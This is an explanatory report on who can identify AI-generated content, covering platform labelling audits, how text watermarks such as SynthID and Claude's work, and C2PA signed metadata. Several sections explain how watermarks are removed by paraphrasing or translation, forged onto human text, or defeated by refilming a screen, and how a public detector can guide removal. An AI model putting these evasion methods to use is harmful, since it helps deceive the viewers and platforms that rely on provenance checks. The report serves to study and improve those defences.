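# Who should make AI output identifiable: the companies that generate it or the platforms that spread it

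## From generator to viewer: who could identify AI output, and when

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell apart from human work or camera recordings. There are two broad ways to identify AI output, that is, to establish that such a system made a particular passage, picture or clip. The company that runs the generator can put a mark, a machine-readable sign of AI origin, in the content or attach one to it, and supply software that detects the mark. Alternatively, an outside firm or a platform (a service that hosts and spreads what other people post, such as a social network or a music streaming service) can inspect the content and estimate how it was made.

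People want AI output to be identifiable for different reasons. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) mentions scams, spam, fabricated pornography, cheating in education and the authenticity of evidence in court, along with AI companies' wish not to train new models on the output of old ones. Lawmakers in the EU, China and California have since made some form of identification compulsory, but they have not all given the job to the same parties. How sensible each choice is depends on what each party knows and controls while it handles the content.

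### The parties between generator and viewer

A fake video starts with a model, and the company that trained the model may not be the one whose name is on the app. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) divides the supply chain for image generators into base model developers, downstream developers who adapt a model, system providers, and deployers who use a system. The provider is the company that offers a generative AI system under its own name. Sometimes one firm fills all these roles, as OpenAI did when it built its DALL-E 3 image model into ChatGPT. Often the provider is a small app maker that rents a model through an API (a network connection to a model that stays on its developer's servers) or runs a downloaded copy.

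Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig generated pictures with 50 popular image systems and found machine-readable marks from 19 of them. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own model in their own app used marks, compared with eleven of the other forty systems. These figures predate the EU's marking duty, which began to apply in August 2026, so they are probably too low by now, but the cause of the gap remains. A developer that adds the mark after generating the picture does so in its own app, so a customer who uses the same model elsewhere may get the picture without it. A mark built into the generation process would be present wherever the model is used. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that nearly all the smaller systems that named their model relied on two developers, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Those two could therefore provide the marking that each small app now has to arrange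 for itself.

When the provider generates the video, it knows more about it than anyone will later. It has the prompt, the account, the time and the finished file, and it can alter the file before the user sees it. It could also keep a copy for what Srinivasan describes as retrieval-based detection, in which the provider stores everything its model produces and later checks a suspect file against the store for exact or close matches. That could work on a file that has lost its mark, though the provider would have to keep every user's output indefinitely. The provider does not know where the file goes after the user downloads it.

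The user knows the video is fake and controls what happens to it next. She can upload it untouched, crop it, add a caption or film it off a screen, and she can tick the platform's disclosure box or leave it blank. Platforms have relied heavily on that box and are now putting some pressure on users to tick it. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Meta began telling creators that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content it detects without a disclosure, until the creator discloses it or asks for a review. But Meta has to detect the content first, and a user who made the video to deceive has no reason to help it do so.

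The platform receives the file in whatever state the user left it. It has no access to the prompt unless it also owns the generator, as Google, Meta and TikTok's parent ByteDance do. Unlike the provider, it knows who posted the video, what else the account has done, how fast the post is spreading and who has complained. It also decides whether a label appears and how widely to recommend the post.

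A June 2025 case shows that a platform can have several signs that a video is AI-generated and still not act. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and its *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) concerns a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source. Two days into the war between Israel and Iran, the page posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from Haifa, which drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, commenters pointed out that it was AI, and Meta's own misinformation classifier queued it for outside fact-checkers, but no human reviewed it. At the time, Meta could automatically attach its AI label only to still images, by reading their metadata. A video received one if the poster disclosed the use of AI or if the case reached the company's policy staff. The Board held that Meta should have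 applied a "High Risk AI" label, and the clues it mentioned that the video was AI-generated included unrealistic white birds flying through the scene.

The viewer comes last and has the least information. She sees a label if there is one. If there is none and she is suspicious, she can now use public tools. An overview by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) describes tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, each built mainly to detect content from the company's own systems. Google's and OpenAI's tools also check for signed metadata. A careful viewer would have to download the clip and try each tool in turn, and might still get four blank results. Srinivasan points out that after a blank result, she may simply not have tried the right company's tool yet. The platform may also have removed the mark when it processed the upload.

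### Four tasks inside one duty

Labelling AI content involves four separate jobs, and a company can do any of them well while the others go undone.

Marking happens at generation or just after it. The mark may be a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the content that software can find with a key or a matching detector. It may also be metadata, a note of origin attached to the file. Metadata that a digital signature protects from tampering is called signed metadata, and its main standard is C2PA, known to the public as Content Credentials. Reading the mark later requires the right software and someone who chooses to run it. Showing a label means giving people a notice they can see or hear. Detecting without a mark means judging from the pixels, sounds or words when content carries no readable sign of its origin.

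Platforms often fail to read the marks that generators add. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains a widely used metadata standard, reviewed a March 2026 audit of platform labels and found images from Meta AI that Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had recorded the AI origin in a standard metadata field that the other three were not checking. Pinterest detected the C2PA data in OpenAI's files but missed it in Google's.

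The publication Indicator audited five platforms by posting more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Whether a label appeared depended on the tool, the upload device and the platform.

Labelling rates were higher six months later. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 files with ten generators in September 2026, uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from a new account, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), and Instagram labelled 14 of 17. The two tests used different generators and quite different numbers of files, so they can't establish a precise trend. Still, the size of Instagram's increase suggests that much of its earlier failure was a matter of priorities. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's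 managing director, took that view of the platforms in general, telling Indicator that "they simply need the will to prioritize it".

The September test separates how well platforms read signals from how well generators add them. Fifteen of the 17 files carried signals that freely available tools could find, so marking had mostly worked, but the platforms still missed about two uploads in five. Only the files from Google's Gemini got a label on every platform in every format the researchers tried. OpenAI's files carried four kinds of signal, but TikTok labelled none of those files.

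Viewers may not see a label even when a post has one. Among the AI-labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, 60% of the labels on Instagram were directly visible. The others were in the post description, a click or two away. On YouTube, 82% were directly visible.

The same researchers examined 400 posts found through searches on subjects such as floods, war and Trump. They judged 43 to be deepfakes under the EU's definition, which roughly means realistic fakes that a viewer could take for real. Fourteen of the 43 had a platform label. Outsiders cannot tell which of the four tasks failed for the other 29. Some may never have had a mark, some may have lost it, and in some cases the platform may not have looked for one.

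Detecting AI output without a mark is the only one of the four tasks that produces an estimate, and platforms treat the result as one. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), since May 2026 the company has automatically labelled videos when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not declared. A creator who disagrees can change the status, unless the label rests on C2PA data showing a fully AI-generated video or on the use of YouTube's own AI tools. The rule lets honest creators correct a wrong label, but it also appears to let dishonest ones remove a correct label.

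The reason for such caution is the false positive rate, the share of human-made items that a detector wrongly labels AI-made. At a rate of 1%, a platform that screened a million human-made videos would label 10,000 of them AI-made. Srinivasan thought even 1% was too high for many practical uses.

Average accuracy can hide whether a detector is useful. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023) gives the example of two detectors. One identifies 1% of machine-written texts perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. The other is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Both have an average accuracy of 50.5% (for the first, 1% plus half of 99%), but the first is useful because someone could safely act on its results for that 1%, while the second is close to worthless.

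### White-box and black-box detection

Tang, Chuang and Hu also supplied the terms researchers use for who is doing the detecting. Their survey, written a few months after ChatGPT's release, divided methods for spotting machine-written text into black-box and white-box detection. In black-box detection, an outsider can only send requests to the model and see its output. The outsider collects samples of human and machine writing and trains a classifier to separate them by differences such as how predictable the wording is. In white-box detection, the detector has full access to the model and can control how it generates text, so that the output carries a hidden watermark. Outside organisations usually do black-box detection, and developers usually do white-box detection.

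Later papers kept the terms "white-box" and "black-box" but defined them differently. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) counts someone as a white-box detector if they see even a few of the source model's output scores, the numbers behind its choice of each next word. *Glimpse* (2024) bases the distinction on access to the scoring model, which the detector uses to measure the text and which may not be the model that wrote it. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), white-box means running the same model that produced the text, and black-box means not knowing which model that was.

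The definitions differ enough to mislead readers. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a freely available model to judge text from a closed commercial one, is white-box by the definition in *Glimpse*. It is black-box by Tang, Chuang and Hu's definition, because the person running it has no inside access to the commercial model. A reader might take a paper's "white-box accuracy" for what a provider could achieve, when the paper tested a tool that any platform could run.

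Deciding who should carry a duty depends on access to the generator, so white-box detection here means detection by someone who controls the generator or holds its watermark key, including a provider searching its own stored output. Black-box detection uses only the content, with no mark to read and no access to the generator. The EU's code of practice calls it forensic detection. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector is a black-box tool, which the EBU overview describes as looking for statistical traces common in AI-made video, whatever the model. Reading signed metadata is neither kind, since anyone with free software can do it. A provider that opens its watermark reader to the public lets outsiders benefit from white-box detection without giving them the key.

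Tang and colleagues thought black-box detection would work less well as models improved and would "ultimately become infeasible", leaving watermarks as the only reliable method. Srinivasan made a similar prediction a year later. But in an experiment that the 2023 survey recounts, rewording watermarked text with a second model cut the watermark detector's accuracy from 97% to 80%. At a false positive rate of 1%, rewording also cut an OpenAI classifier's detection rate for machine text from 100% to roughly 80%.

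### Three test clips

Three invented cases allow technologies and laws to be compared on the same footing. In each, a private person makes a realistic video of a politician doing something that never happened, and posts it on a large platform without saying that it is AI. The poster is a private person so that the cases test what the provider and the platform do when the law may not require the poster to disclose that the video is AI. EU law, for example, exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity from its disclosure rule for deepfakes.

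Clip A comes from a provider that marks its output. The person uploads the file unchanged, and the mark reaches the platform intact.

Clip B comes from the same provider and started with the same mark, but the mark is no longer readable when the platform receives the file. The person may have stripped it on purpose, but it can also be lost by accident. In an earlier test by Indicator, saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform removed the metadata that many services rely on, and so did cropping.

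The person made Clip C on a home computer with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The video never had a mark. The developer may have shipped the model with marking code, but Srinivasan notes that disabling such code can be as easy as deleting a few lines. No company has a record of the video either.

The platform cannot tell clips B and C apart because neither has a readable mark. Many genuine recordings have no readable mark either. Only clip B has a provider that could recognise it as its own output, if the provider had kept a copy. Clip A should be easy to identify, but in June 2025 Facebook would have shown it without a label because Meta's systems could not yet read marks in video.

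We need to test each technology and each law against all three clips. The questions are who could have identified the video at the time, whom the law requires to try, and who bears the consequences when the attempt fails, either because a fake went out to 700,000 people without a label or because a platform labeled a real video as AI-generated.

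## Watermarks that the provider embeds and reads: SynthID and Claude's text watermark

If the mark on clip B was metadata, the poster could have lost it by saving the video to a laptop. A watermark is harder to lose by accident because it stays with the content through a copy and paste, and often through a screenshot. But normally only the provider can read it, so a platform that wants to label watermarked content depends on the provider to embed the mark and supply a way to read it.

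### Counting favoured words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to hide a signal in these draws.

Before drawing each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token and draws as usual. The split changes from one token to the next, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in another, and a reader sees no pattern. The bonus often tips the choice towards a green token when several words fit about equally well, but it hardly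 matters when one word scores far above the rest, as "Obama" does after "Barack".

The detector does not need the model. With the key, it can rebuild the split at every position and count the green tokens. Someone writing without the key hits the green list only by luck, so a surplus of green tokens is evidence of the watermark. The test measures the surplus as

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation around that number.

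If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 100 green tokens. If the detector counts 128, then z = 28/√50 = 3.96, and chance alone produces a score at least that high in about one in 27,000 texts. A platform that checked a million human-written posts of this length and flagged every such score would wrongly flag about 37.

If someone rewrites the second half of the text, the first 100 tokens still contain about 64 green ones, but the new 100 contain about 50, so the total falls to 114. The score drops to 1.98, which human text reaches by chance about once in 42 texts. A platform that acted on a score that low would flag about 24,000 of its million human posts.

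Scattered changes weaken the watermark more than replacing one block of the same length. Each token's list depends on the token before it, so replacing one token also changes the list for the next. If someone replaced half the tokens at random places, only about a quarter of the tokens would be both unchanged and preceded by an unchanged token. The total would fall to about 107 and z to about 1, which one in six unmarked texts would reach.

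The watermark in this example is fairly weak. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a larger bonus and generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens, which contained 159.5 green tokens on average, giving a z of 8.4. With the threshold at 4, the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed left little freedom in the wording, such as passages the model had memorised. Someone could rewrite half of a typical text in one block and z would still be slightly above 4. But a larger bonus also pushes the model towards words that fit less well, which limits how large it can be.

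A watermark is also easier to detect in a longer text. If 64% of tokens are green, z is 1.98 for a text of 50 tokens and 7.9 for a text of 800, so a watermark that works well on an essay may be useless on a short post.

The figure of one in 27,000 is also optimistic. The formula treats every token as a separate coin toss, but people repeat phrases, and a repeated phrase scores the same way each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test's actual false positive rate was consistently higher than the theoretical one.

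### SynthID's tournament

Google's SynthID is a set of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. Google put the text version, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot in 2024 and published the method in *Nature* that year. SynthID-Text works without adding a bonus to the scores of certain words, as some other text watermarks do. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) both explain how it works.

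At each position the software draws several candidate tokens using the model's ordinary probabilities, so likely tokens turn up more often. It gives each candidate a row of zeros and ones, with one digit per secret key. Each digit is computed from its key, the few preceding tokens and the candidate itself. The software then pairs the candidates off in a knockout tournament. In the first round it compares their first digits, where a 1 beats a 0, and breaks ties at random. The second round uses the second digit, and so on until one candidate is left, which becomes the next token. Each round halves the field, so a tournament of m rounds needs 2^m draws.

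Even a single round makes 1s more common. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely and no other word fits. Half the time both draws are the same word, and its digit is a 1 with probability one half. The other half of the time the draws differ, and the winner's digit is a 1 unless both words have a 0, so the probability is three quarters. Overall, the chosen word has a 1 in 62.5% of cases. The detector averages these digits over the whole text, and unmarked text averages near 50%. If only one word fits, both draws are that word and the probability stays at 50%, so that position adds nothing to the signal.

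The key is as likely to favour "big" as "large" at any one point, so across many contexts each word appears as often as it would without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues write that using one fixed key has the side effect of making several answers to the same prompt more alike. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that does change the model's probabilities and gives the detector a clearer signal.

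Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google tested the watermark on live users by analysing about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and comparing how often users gave them a thumbs up or a thumbs down. It found no statistically significant difference. This is reassuring but not surprising, because the test covered only the setting designed to leave single responses unchanged, as Nemecek and colleagues point out. Google also ran the test itself and released only aggregate results.

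Nemecek and colleagues tested the watermark themselves, using the public code and two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 500 prompts for prose, the watermark changed the text no more than a different random seed did. On 364 programming problems, it did not measurably change how often Gemma's code passed its tests, but it lowered Llama's pass rate from 63.8% to 60.7%. At least with this method, watermarking seems to harm writing less than feared, but detection is weak, especially on code.

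### Images, audio and video

Heise's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* explains that software watermarks an image by altering its pixels in a specific pattern that machines can read but the eye cannot see. For video, Google DeepMind (2024) built on its image and audio method and marked every frame, so a few seconds cut from a longer clip should still contain the mark. An image watermark can also hold a unique identifier, which according to Heise may make it possible to restore lost metadata. By contrast, the published version of SynthID-Text holds no message, and its detector returns only a score.

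By May 2026 Google had used SynthID to mark over 100 billion pictures and clips, along with enough audio to play for 60,000 years (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). Other companies have since adopted it, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. OpenAI uses SynthID for images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex or its API, and Nvidia planned to build it into its Cosmos models. A platform needs fewer detectors if more generators share one watermark.

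Anyone can upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it, as Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes. Google extended the checks to Search and Chrome in May 2026, and they now also cover video and audio. These tools don't help a social network much, because it can't check millions of uploads one at a time through a chatbot. Google has a detection API for organisations, which could register for early access, according to InfoQ (2026).

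OpenAI combines SynthID with signed metadata because the metadata can carry more information about where a file came from, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. With both in place, the accidental version of clip B would no longer be a hard case, because the watermark should still be in the frames and a platform with the right reader could label the video. But the platform still has to run the reader, and platforms often miss marks that are present, as the September upload test showed.

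*Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* reports that a few hobbyists claim to have found ways to remove the image watermark, and that Google says none of them work. Google has an obvious interest in saying so. People outside Google with full access to the detector would give a more reliable answer.

### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026 to comply with the EU's marking duty. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark key and a few preceding words, instead of a random number, determine the choice between equally good words. Anthropic does not apply the watermark where an exact output is required, and it acknowledges that code generally contains less of the watermark than other text.

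New models have the watermark from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. Anthropic's support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 models, from the newest Fable and Mythos models back to Opus 3. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. Many image generators lack this coverage when customers use the model outside its developer's own app. Google's text watermark was similarly limited at first. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* found no reliable evidence of a watermark in Gemini 1.5's API output, which matched Google's statement that it marked text only in the Gemini app and on the web.

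For six of Anthropic's older models, the text may not reliably contain the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model varies its word choice. The scheme does not cover video or audio because, as United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes, Claude does not natively generate either.

Anthropic offers its detector, which is in private preview, to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected companies that must check their own Claude output. It does not list social networks or ordinary readers among those eligible. Anthropic can therefore tell whether a post probably came from Claude, and a newspaper may be able to, but the platform that would have to label the post may not be able to.

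Anthropic also says the watermark contains no information about users, but nobody outside the company can confirm that. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding the key that fits. The text would contain nothing extra, and no outside test could reveal whether a provider does this. They don't suggest that Anthropic does. They propose an independent audit of how the company manages its keys, but no accredited body exists yet to carry one out.

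It takes outsiders a lot of work even to detect the watermark. In September 2026 Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1 using only prompts and answers. With fixed keys, the same preceding tokens always push the model towards the same words. The test therefore had Claude write a sentence containing a forty-digit number and then pick one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in their last digit. If the choice of fruit changed with that digit in the same way across sentences with different openings, a key was probably influencing the choice.

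Ten earlier versions of the test had found nothing. In the final one, Fable's rate of choosing its favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two sibling models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the digits, which broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also varied by 59 points. Under the test's plan, the result was therefore inconclusive.

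Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the two siblings, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as marked. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5's figure rose from 12 points to 47, with no refusals and a pattern close to Fable's. Haiku 4.5 still showed nothing. Desyatirikov used the default settings, so the gap in Anthropic's coverage of older models does not explain that result. Desyatirikov concludes that Fable most plausibly does have a watermark. The test took thousands of answers and can only suggest whether a model uses a watermark, so a teacher or moderator could not use it to find out whether Claude wrote a particular text.

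Within days of the announcement, developers offered tools for users who wanted to remove the watermark. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, reports that the most popular, by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer, took about five hours to build and passed 14,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest. Many of the tools focused on stripping metadata or hidden characters, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026). Stripping these doesn't affect the watermark, which is a pattern in the choice of words, and Anthropic says it inserts no hidden characters. Meyer's tool also rewrites the text, but it doesn't guarantee that this removes the watermark, and users can't check without access to the detector.

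### How much rewriting a watermark survives

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely and that a complete rewrite will. Most of the independent evidence is consistent with this. That evidence comes from tests of the public SynthID-Text code on open models, because the companies do not let outsiders test the deployed systems.

Watermarked text can be hard to detect even when no one has edited it. Nemecek and colleagues set their detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It caught 39% of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. For code, it did little better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so they contained nothing to detect.

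*SAMark*, a 2026 paper that proposes a competing watermark, reported a much higher detection rate for SynthID, 99% to 100% on clean text at the same false positive rate. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, used a detector that recognised only 6 of 30 watermarked texts. They treated scores within 0.03 of 0.5 as uncertain, and unmarked text scores about 0.5, so the low result may partly reflect a poorly tuned detector. Detection rates can depend on the model, the length of the texts, the strength of the watermark and the type of detector. Because of this, and because Anthropic has not published its settings or error rates, it is hard to say how well Claude's own detector performs.

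Paraphrasing hurts detection in all of these tests. In *SAMark* (2026), SynthID's detection rate fell to between 23% and 59% under most attacks. Tamim and Khan recount an earlier benchmark in which it fell from 99.8% to 49.8% under moderate paraphrasing, and a single pass through ChatGPT brought every watermark's detection rate below 30%. In their own experiment, they reworded texts with a small open model and kept only the versions that stayed close to the original meaning. The detector missed 58 of the 59 paraphrases whose originals it had recognised as SynthID text.

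Translation does similar damage. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the watermark does not survive it, and Anthropic's support page lists translation as one reason Claude's text may have no detectable mark. But if Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation has Claude's watermark even when a person wrote the original.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker would have to change roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove the watermark. That is hard for a person editing by hand, but a second language model can reword the whole text in seconds. Nemecek and colleagues describe a proof that an attacker who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Cheap language models can now do both fairly well.

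OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it, for reasons that overlapped with the complaints about Claude's. It worried that people could easily remove the watermark, that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong accusations at scale, and that it would place a heavier burden on people who use AI because they are writing in a second language.

These results matter most for people who want to deceive. A student who pastes an answer from Claude unchanged, or a website that publishes thousands of unedited articles, will probably leave a readable trace if the passages are long enough, but a propagandist can probably avoid leaving one by running each text through another model.

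### Forged and misleading marks

Attackers can also forge a watermark in human-written text so that it looks machine-made, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats. Tamim and Khan mention experiments that forged both SynthID-Text and green-list watermarks this way.

Making a watermark harder to remove can make forgery easier, which the survey treats as a basic trade-off. If someone changes a few words in a genuine Claude answer so that it recommends the opposite, a watermark that survives edits will still point to Claude. A fragile watermark would avoid this, but ordinary paraphrasing would also remove it.

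If video watermarks could be forged, a politician's supporters could add an AI mark to a genuine recording of a scandal, and a platform that automatically labels every marked video would then tell viewers it was fake. None of the three test clips covers this case. Platforms need to let people appeal these labels, even though a watermark seems much stronger evidence than a guess from the pixels.

Most misleading watermarks will probably have innocent causes. Someone who writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it gets a watermarked text, and so does someone who asks for a heavy edit. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Meyer objects that the system "treats authorship as a binary thing". Light proofreading is less of a concern, because Claude may change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

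People who never used the watermarked model also face some risk. Tamim and Khan had their paraphrasing model reword human-written texts, and the SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 (5.4%) as AI-made. They found no such flags among 237 texts with either of the other two watermarks they tested. The small sample and the narrow uncertain band make 5.4% a poor estimate for any real product, but the companies would have to publish their own error rates to show that they do better.

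### Open and restricted detectors

With Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark, the provider could either publish the detection software so that others, such as social networks, could run it, or keep it private and answer requests through an API. Google has opened its checks for images, audio and video to the public, but Nemecek and colleagues found in September that no public tool could test the text watermarks deployed by Google or Anthropic.

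With an open detector, a platform could check every post, a reader could check a suspicious one, and a person accused of passing off AI text could check the accusation. But the detector would also help people remove the watermark. At present, a user of Meyer's tool has to guess whether it worked. With a detector, the user could keep changing the text until the watermark was no longer detected. A detector that shows a score instead of a yes or no would make this even easier, because the user could see which changes were working. A forger could use the same feedback to add the watermark to text that the AI didn't write.

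The key needs more protection than the detector. In the green-list scheme, anyone with the key can not only count green words but also choose them deliberately to produce a convincing forgery. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, says the laboratories tightly control both their detectors and their keys.

Keeping the detector secret probably protects the watermark less than it seems to. Paraphrasing removes most text watermarks even when the person doing it has no access to the detector and can't confirm that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues similarly argue that publishing the watermark's settings, such as its strength and the point at which the software switches it off for predictable text, would not make removal easier, because the attacks that work don't use them. Restricting the detector also shuts out people who would use it honestly. For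 text, there seems to be a strong case for wider access, particularly for platforms.

The risk is greater for images and video. Their watermarks may survive a screenshot or a crop, so an attacker can learn more from repeated checks. Yet these are the formats Google has opened to public checking. It may have decided that public checking is worth the extra help to attackers, or it may be confident that the watermark will withstand attacks.

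Some designs avoid the choice between a public detector and a secret one. Cryptographers have proposed two-key watermarks, which anyone can verify with a public key but only the provider can create. Another design, *VOW* (2026), would let an outsider confirm that a detection result matches a key the provider has committed to. This would guard against a provider that gives false answers, but not against paraphrasing. VOW caught fewer than 10% of watermarked texts after GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote them.

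In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) accept that no watermark can withstand an attacker who keeps adapting. They propose that detectors issue signed reports, and that providers certify a system before release and recalibrate it afterwards. Nemecek and colleagues want error rates published and want people to be able to dispute a result without relying solely on the provider. For now, a writer whose text Anthropic's detector wrongly attributes to Claude can challenge the finding only with Anthropic's help.

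## Signed metadata and what platforms do with it: C2PA

Signed metadata needs no restricted detector, because the record is stored in the file in readable form. Its main standard, C2PA, is named after the group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other partners began the work in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

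### What a manifest contains

C2PA calls each record a manifest, a bundle of data that is usually a few kilobytes and is normally embedded in the image, audio or video file. A manifest consists of a set of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025).

Once the picture exists, the generator's software writes the assertions, which are statements about it. The standard defines 20 kinds and companies can add their own, but only two are compulsory. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited" and is the usual place to state that an AI model made the picture. The other, the hard binding, ties the manifest to this file.

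It does so with a hash. The software runs the file's bytes, except those of the manifest itself, through SHA-256, a function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit number, and writes the result into the hard binding. Changing even one of those bytes changes about half the bits of the number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same number.

Next it hashes each assertion, collects the hashes in the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. If someone later edits an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also edit the claim, the signature no longer verifies, and they can't make a new one in the provider's name without the provider's key.

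Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate that identifies the key's owner. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to confirm that a site is genuine. A certification authority issues it, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. To get a certificate from one of them, a company has to put its product through C2PA's conformance programme. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, this involves a legal agreement and evidence of how the product protects its keys. The certificate also contains an assurance level, 1 or 2, that reflects how secure the product is.

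Certificates expire, so a signer can ask an outside time-stamping authority to confirm that the manifest existed at a given moment. The signature then remains usable after the certificate runs out. A camera without an internet connection can add the time-stamp later, provided its certificate is still valid.

When someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software writes and signs a new manifest that lists the old picture as an "ingredient". A collage would have several ingredients, and a prompt can also be one. So a file can build up a history in which each step has its own signature.

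A verifier, the software that reads all this, hashes the file and compares the result with the hard binding, checks the assertions against the claim and the claim against the signature, and traces the certificate to the trust list. The documentation for one open-source verifier, Docs.rs' *ValidationState*, lists three possible results: invalid, valid and trusted. For example, the maker of clip C could write a manifest stating that a camera recorded the video and sign it with a home-made certificate. The verifier would rate it "valid", because nothing has changed since the signature, but not "trusted", because no authority on the list issued the certificate.

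### What a trusted signature proves

A trusted result proves that a product with an accepted certificate signed these statements about exactly this file. C2PA validation does not check whether the statements are true. In C2PA's model, whether to believe them depends on who signed them.

This is nearly always enough for AI output. OpenAI has no reason to state falsely that its own model made a picture, so a platform that finds OpenAI's trusted signature on clip A can label the clip without checking further. The label could still mislead someone about how much AI was involved, since a person can give a generator a real photograph and ask for a small change.

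Someone could play clip C on a good monitor and film it with a camera that signs its recordings. The signature would be genuine, and the statement that a camera made the recording would be true. C2PA's *FAQs* claim that faking Content Credentials would mean breaking current cryptography, which is fair about the signature, but this trick is easier and doesn't require faking one.

A missing manifest proves nothing about a file's origin. Most cameras in use have never written one, and the owner of an old family photo can't be expected to supply one. Still, the World Privacy Forum warns that people can trust a file less because it lacks C2PA data. If platforms start to treat signed recordings as normal, people with older phones will find it harder to convince others that their footage is genuine.

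### Who writes the data and who reads it

The coalition had more than 300 members in September 2025, and the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, counts more than 6,000. Membership is a poor measure of whether a company's products support the standard. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet in March 2026 Indicator found that images and videos from meta.ai did not seem to contain Content Credentials. A company can also build the standard into its products without joining. C2PA's public list of conforming products is a better guide, because C2PA has reviewed the products on it.

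OpenAI and Google's Gemini write C2PA manifests, though in March they used different versions of the standard. OpenAI has since announced that its products conform to it. Meta AI instead relies on the IPTC metadata field, which is unsigned, so anyone with a metadata editor can change it.

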